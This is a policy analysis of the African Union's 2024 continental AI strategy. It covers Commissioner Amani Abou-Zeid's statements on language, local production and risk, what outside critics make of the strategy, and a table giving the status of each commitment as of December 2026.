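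Two pages later, the African Union gives the $1.5 trillion figure and concludes from it that the marginal return on investment in AI is high. This doesn't follow, because a return also depends on the cost of the investment. A finance minister choosing between a data centre and rural clinics would need to know what each would cost and what the next dollar spent on it would achieve, and a total for the whole continent doesn't show that, even if it is correct.

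### Languages, local production and computing

Abou-Zeid has most consistently asked that AI fit African conditions. In June 2024 she told the ministers that AI systems should reflect Africa's "diversity, languages, culture, history, and geographical contexts", and she made the same point in the August speech. The reason is partly practical, since a speech tool in a clinic is of little use if it cannot understand the patients. The strategy attributes the shortage of such tools in African languages to a lack of data.

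In Paris she also gave an ethical reason, calling the preservation of African heritage, languages and traditions "a crucial ethical issue" and saying that developers must respect and protect this legacy. At the same summit she asked for an environment "where data flows freely, while respecting privacy and security". These aims can conflict. A developer abroad could use freely available recordings of folk tales or traditional remedies without violating anyone's privacy, and the community they came from might get nothing. The strategy lists this kind of appropriation as a risk. In the quoted remarks, Abou-Zeid doesn't say which aim should come first.

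Her best-known theme is that Africa should produce technology as well as consume it. This comes from a paraphrase of remarks that were not specifically about AI. According to the African Union's account of the June session, she said the African Digital Compact would help Africa lead in the digital economy by inventing and making things, not only buying them. In her view, this would take a strong pool of talent and more partnerships between governments and companies. In the August speech, she applied a similar idea to AI, describing a global market that would reach $255.8 billion by 2033 as a "vast opportunity for Africa".

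In Paris she said more about what production would require, namely investment in "robust infrastructure, from high-performance computing to skilled AI talent". This is sensible, because African developers without their own computing power have to rent it or adapt models that others have trained. But in the quoted passages she doesn't say how much computing Africa needs, where it should go or who should pay. The strategy had left those questions open seven months earlier, so a specific proposal from her would have been useful.

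### How much weight she gives to risk

Little of what Abou-Zeid said about AI concerns risk. Only one of the foreword's seven paragraphs mentions risks or challenges. It lists "minimising risks" third among five focus areas and refers to "societal, ethical, security and legal challenges" without describing any. Some optimism is normal in a foreword, since it is meant to recommend the document. The June press release likewise mentions "minimizing the risks" only once, in its paraphrase of her speech.

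Her later statements are a little more specific. In the August speech she named "rights infringements and misuse". In Paris she warned that AI systems "that are not carefully designed can perpetuate existing inequalities", and called for frameworks to protect citizens' rights and freedoms. Three or four short texts are too few to show that her views changed, and the Paris audience may have expected more on ethics than the ministers who were about to vote on a strategy did.

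The warning about inequality is her clearest statement on risk, and it applies to one of the successes in the same press release. The African Union praises algorithms that use "alternative data" to decide whether people without bank accounts can get small loans. If a lender's model relied on records of phone use and online payments, it would have less information about women, because fewer African women than men are online, as Abou-Zeid had pointed out in Zimbabwe. The lender might then turn down some women who would have repaid. A regulator could require lenders to compare their error rates for men and women. Abou-Zeid's quoted remarks support rules of this kind in general but don't include any specific proposals.

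### Alignment and military AI

In these statements, Abou-Zeid does not mention loss of control, the alignment problem or extreme risks from advanced AI. It was Moorosi, the chair of the June 2024 session, who asked that work on alignment consider Africa's "unique needs and contexts". Moorosi had just said that Africa's position must include the capability to develop its own technologies and equitable access to them.

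Moorosi seems to have been concerned with whose values and needs AI systems would serve. Her remark doesn't address whether developers can make a very capable system reliably pursue any intended goal, which researchers also ask. Abou-Zeid asked for systems that reflect African languages and cultures, which is close to Moorosi's concern, but she didn't connect her request to alignment.

Abou-Zeid also took part that month in the first session on AI held by the AU's Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts on the continent. allAfrica's report on the session lists her as a participant but includes nothing she said. It is mainly about Ahmed Nihad Abdel Latif, the director of a Cairo centre for conflict resolution, who said that AI could help prevent conflicts by predicting them early, but warned that it could also spread false information and hostile rhetoric. According to the strategy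 endorsed the following month, a false prediction of conflict could start an arms build-up.

Her silence on advanced AI is weak evidence of what she believed. AI was a small part of a portfolio that also covered energy and transport. Kessben Online's *Africa Unites to Harness Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development*, a report on her July 2024 briefing, has one sentence on the AI strategy and far more on solar power, clean cooking, railways and aviation fuel. She may also have said things that the press office left out.

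The Paris summit is more telling because it was a successor to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the strategy had by then called for the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on existential risks. If Abou-Zeid raised these risks there, the African Union did not report it.

Abou-Zeid has shared credit for the strategy with UNESCO. At the Broadband Commission, which promotes internet access, she listed "the AI Strategy with UNESCO" among the Union's achievements, according to the African Union's *AU Commissioner highlights the Power of Meaningful Connections and Resilience*. UNESCO co-founded the commission, so this was partly a courtesy to a host. Still, it is a more modest account than the speaker biography that credits her with launching Africa's AI effort.

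Abou-Zeid appears to have made her last public statement on AI in Paris. The press release called her the "outgoing" commissioner, and she left office a month later. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the AU Commission's new chairperson, and Lerato Mataboge, Abou-Zeid's successor, represented the Commission when the Global AI Summit on Africa opened in Kigali in April 2025, according to ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025).

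## Outside assessments and what has been carried out

Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that the AU wrote the strategy mainly to present an African position in the UN's negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, rather than to govern AI in Africa. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, two months after the Executive Council endorsed the strategy, so on this view the strategy had served its main purpose before its own timetable began.

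### A plan or a negotiating paper?

Yilma and Wodajo's best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, who told the Executive Council in July 2024 that the strategy and the African Digital Compact would serve as "advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the UN talks. They also point to the timing, since the first draft of the UN compact came out in April 2024 and they date most of the work on the strategy to between April and July. Finally, they cite the three requests the Council made to member states when it endorsed the texts.

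The speech is hard to dismiss, because Faki ran the institution that had written the strategy and was telling ministers what it was for. The requests are weaker evidence. Only one is about the UN compact, and it is for states to have their UN missions argue for the African Digital Compact, not the AI strategy. Another is about carrying out the strategy.

The strategy's timetable also counts against the argument. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) sets out five years of work starting in 2025, after the UN talks had ended. The AU also planned an index of how ready each state is for AI and a web dashboard to show progress. It gave member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy at home by writing and implementing their own. None of this would have helped diplomats at the talks in New York. But a timetable is easy to write, so it shows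 what the AU said it would do and not how much it cared.

The UN deadline probably explains why the AU finished the strategy when it did, but the strategy may still have had other uses. Yilma and Wodajo partly allow for this, since they also discuss the strategy as a framework for national strategies.

Their complaint about domestication seems stronger. Domesticating a treaty normally means passing laws and giving institutions new powers. In her foreword, Abou-Zeid urged states to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", but in much of the text domestication appears to mean writing another strategy. Elsewhere the AU asks states to amend their laws on data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property. A government could either write a strategy or amend its laws and say it had complied.

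Yilma and Wodajo compare this with Europe, where the European Commission set out its first AI strategy in April 2018 and hinted at legislation that December, and the AI Act followed in 2024. By that standard, the AU isn't late. But the AU has not said how its strategy would lead to a treaty or other continental rules, and a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

It is also hard to show that the strategy worked as a negotiating paper. The UN compact's main commitments on AI were to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. Yilma and Wodajo see hardly any room in these for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki had said were at stake.

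### Ambition, money and security

In *Strategic paradox*, a study for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov (2025) analysed 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Most were broader digital policies or communiqués, and Turobov takes them as a sign of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and poor coordination.

The main finding is that the AU treats a lack of capacity as a reason to plan. The AU acknowledges in its documents that about 590 million Africans have no electricity and that nearly 300 million live more than 50 km from a fibre or cable connection, and it uses such figures to argue for immediate action. Planning first can make sense, since a ministry may need a plan before it can ask a development bank for money. Turobov worries that the plans exceed what existing institutions can fund or enforce. An analysis of documents can't show whether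 they do, because it doesn't cover what has been built.

Turobov calls the targets due by 2025 "the decisive test". That seems a year too early. The AU's first phase covers 2025 and 2026, so December 2026 is a fairer time to check.

Segun and colleagues, who reviewed national policies as well as the strategy, are more positive about the strategy, calling it a "big step forward" and welcoming its attention to inclusion and equity. Their main reservation is that its success depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn its principles into enforceable rules. They also find too little on technical safety measures, such as systems to detect misinformation.

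Yilma and Wodajo think the drafters borrowed too much from abroad. They note that two of the three foreign models named in the governance section were not laws, because Canada had not enacted its AI bill and the UK had not formally introduced an AI regulation.

The most recent criticism on security comes from Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU's Peace and Security Council and is unconnected to Abou-Zeid despite the shared name. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) think the Council should pay more attention to autonomous weapons, algorithmic targeting and the misuse of facial recognition. They also warn that AI initiatives in several parts of the AU may not fit together, and they want one framework for all of them. That risk looks real, given the earlier overlap between the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD.

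### The Malabo comparison

CIPESA, a Ugandan organisation that works on internet policy, has compared the strategy with the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The AU adopted the treaty in 2014, but it took nine years to enter into force because states were slow to ratify it. Governments might be even slower to carry out the strategy, because it is not binding.

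The AI strategy is non-binding, so the Commission could start work as soon as ministers had endorsed it, without waiting for states to ratify it. However, this also left the AU without any means of making states comply.

States' actions while the treaty was pending may be a better guide. According to Yilma and Wodajo, they passed laws inspired directly by the EU and the Council of Europe, and most African countries now have laws on both data protection and cybercrime. The result was national laws without much of a common approach. The same could easily happen with AI. Ethiopia's draft AI law already follows the EU's AI Act in grading systems by risk and banning some.

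Dersso and Habu suggest that the Peace and Security Council build on the commitments states made by ratifying the treaty, which is now in force. This would give the AU binding rules for some of the harms on its list, such as misuse of personal data, without waiting for a new treaty on AI.

### Abou-Zeid's last months

Abou-Zeid stayed in office for nearly eight months after the endorsement, until Lerato Mataboge took over in March 2025. The AU had scheduled only "preparatory activities" for 2024, so about ten weeks of the first phase fell within her term. It would be unfair to expect much to have been carried out in that time.

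The AU did make progress on one commitment, an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security. In February 2025 the Commission's political affairs department issued terms of reference for an advisory group on the subject. The group first met on 6 March, a week before Abou-Zeid's successor took the oath, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*. Abou-Zeid's department convened the meeting jointly with political affairs.

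Amani Africa treats this advisory group as the expert group from the strategy, which seems right because the two have the same subject. But the group began with a request from the Peace and Security Council on 13 June 2024, five weeks before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy. The Peace and Security Council put the political affairs department in charge, in coordination with Abou-Zeid's department. She therefore deserves some credit for the group, but the political affairs department deserves more.

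### Under Lerato Mataboge

Three weeks after Mataboge took office, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. It ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which the AU and almost all of its member states signed. The signatories backed an African AI Scientific Panel to supply research on AI's risks and benefits. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the panel, since the UN had already agreed to set up one with a similar role. Segun and colleagues write that the declaration has little on AI safety.

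The declaration also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money. That is more than 370 times what the AU planned to spend on all its programmes in 2025. The *Rapport Annuel des Activités de l'Union Africaine et de ses Organes*, the AU's annual report for 2025, estimates that Africa needs $155 billion of infrastructure investment a year and currently gets a little over half of that. The AI fund would have to compete with road and power station projects for many of the same investors.

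A year later, there was still no AU fund. In its April 2026 *Communiqué* (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI", which would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. The Council did not mention $60 billion or say whether it meant the fund proposed in Kigali.

In May 2025, Ethiopia's government and the AU Commission held a policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa. According to AU-PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme, it drew participants from more than 40 African countries, including heads of state and ministers. The Peace and Security Council later credited the dialogue with emphasising that AI is a strategic priority for Africa. That emphasis helps draw attention to AI, but the Executive Council had in effect said the same thing ten months before the dialogue.

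In February 2026, the AU's heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as their champion for AI and digital health. They also agreed to hold an AI for Africa Conference every year, following the first in Cape Town in September 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 17 February, Mataboge signed a memorandum with Google on AI, cloud infrastructure and other digital work. The African Union (2026) described the agreement as guided by the strategy and aimed at "sovereign digital capacity".

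Two months later, the Peace and Security Council called for data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. Those demands will be hard to reconcile with a partnership with Google, whose leading models are proprietary. The AU will have to decide how much control to give up in exchange for faster access to computing.

At the same meeting, the Council called for AI rules in line with "meaningful human control", restoring the word the strategy had left out, but it still proposed no rule of its own.

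Like Abou-Zeid, Mataboge deserves only part of the credit. Rwanda hosted the Kigali summit, Ethiopia led the Addis Ababa dialogue, and the Peace and Security Council sets its own agenda. The Google memorandum is the clearest example of something she did herself. Another new body, the Africa AI Council, is not part of the AU. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, set it up in November 2025, and the AU's infrastructure commissioner has one seat on the alliance's board, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

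### Where each commitment stands

"Not found" in this table is a weaker verdict than "not done", because the AU can set up a body without much publicity.

| Commitment | Status in December 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | Begun; published text not found | AU statement of April 2025, carried by ENA |
| General AI advisory board | Not found | Promised for 2025–2026 by the African Union |
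| Regional AI Ethics Board | Not found | Proposed in July 2024 by the African Union, without a date |
| Expert group on peace and security | Done | First meeting in March 2025, reported by Amani Africa |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Not found | General AI conference made annual in February 2026, reported by Amani Africa |
| National AI strategies | Begun | "Close to a dozen" in 2025, counted by Yilma and Wodajo |

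The evidence for the implementation plan is thin. In a statement that Future Media News (2025) published on 5 April 2025, the AU said it was supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". The plan should supply the costs, owners and dates that the strategy lacks, but the statement doesn't show whether it does.

The expert group exists, but its main product, a study of AI's effects on peace, security and democracy, is late. The group has nine members, and its chair, Samson Itodo, was appointed for four years, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. In June 2024 the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission for the study "as soon as possible". In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to finish it more quickly, along with a common African position on AI.

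This group could also take on some of the missing advisory board's work. The Council now wants it to help the Commission monitor AI generally and recommend "regulatory policies and frameworks", which goes well beyond military questions.

The annual AI for Africa Conference shouldn't count as the promised safety conference unless safety becomes its main subject, and Amani Africa does not describe it as mainly about safety. In 2025, Segun and colleagues still recommended an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that none existed yet.

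Another commitment for the first phase was a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council told the Commission to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI, which suggests that the AU had no such centre eight months before the phase was due to end.

Some of these ideas are older than the strategy. Turobov found a 2018 AU proposal for a pan-African charter on ethical AI. The Peace and Security Council called for an African charter on AI in March 2025, and in April 2026 it was still advocating "frameworks/charter".

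### National strategies

The AU listed six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in July 2024, and Yilma and Wodajo counted "close to a dozen" in 2025. At least part of the increase comes from different counting rules. Yilma and Wodajo name eight countries, the AU's six plus Ghana and Ethiopia. They date Ghana's strategy to 2022, but in 2024 the AU listed Ghana among the countries still working on a policy. Ethiopia's Council of Ministers endorsed its policy in 2024, the same year as the continental strategy.

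The total may have risen since, and more strategies are on the way. Gabon was about to finalise one for 2026–2030 at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). The East African Community, a regional bloc, had a draft strategy before its ministers that month (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

South Africa's draft national AI policy collapsed, and the redraft was slipping to March 2027, according to *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). The title quotes the communications minister, Solly Malatsi. South Africa had pushed for continental work on AI since 2020, so a country's enthusiasm at the AU evidently doesn't guarantee a policy at home.

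AI laws are rarer than AI strategies in Africa. In 2025 Yilma and Wodajo knew of proposed AI laws only in Ethiopia and Morocco, and neither had passed. Morocco had drafted its bill without first writing an AI strategy, so a country doesn't need a national strategy before it drafts a law.

A new national strategy does not by itself show that the continental one caused it. Governments were writing them long before July 2024, starting with Mauritius in 2018, and interest in AI has grown everywhere since ChatGPT appeared. Other organisations also help with drafting, such as the development partners that reviewed Gabon's text. Egypt mostly influenced the continental strategy rather than the reverse, since it was already working on its own strategy when it proposed a common African approach.

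Better evidence of the continental strategy's influence would be a government that changed its draft AI strategy after the AU's text came out, or that got staff or money from the Commission to write one. Promises of ethical AI and better skills are weaker evidence, because many countries would make them without the AU. If several countries adopted a less common measure, such as the kind of public register of AI systems that the AU recommends, the continental strategy would be a much more likely source.
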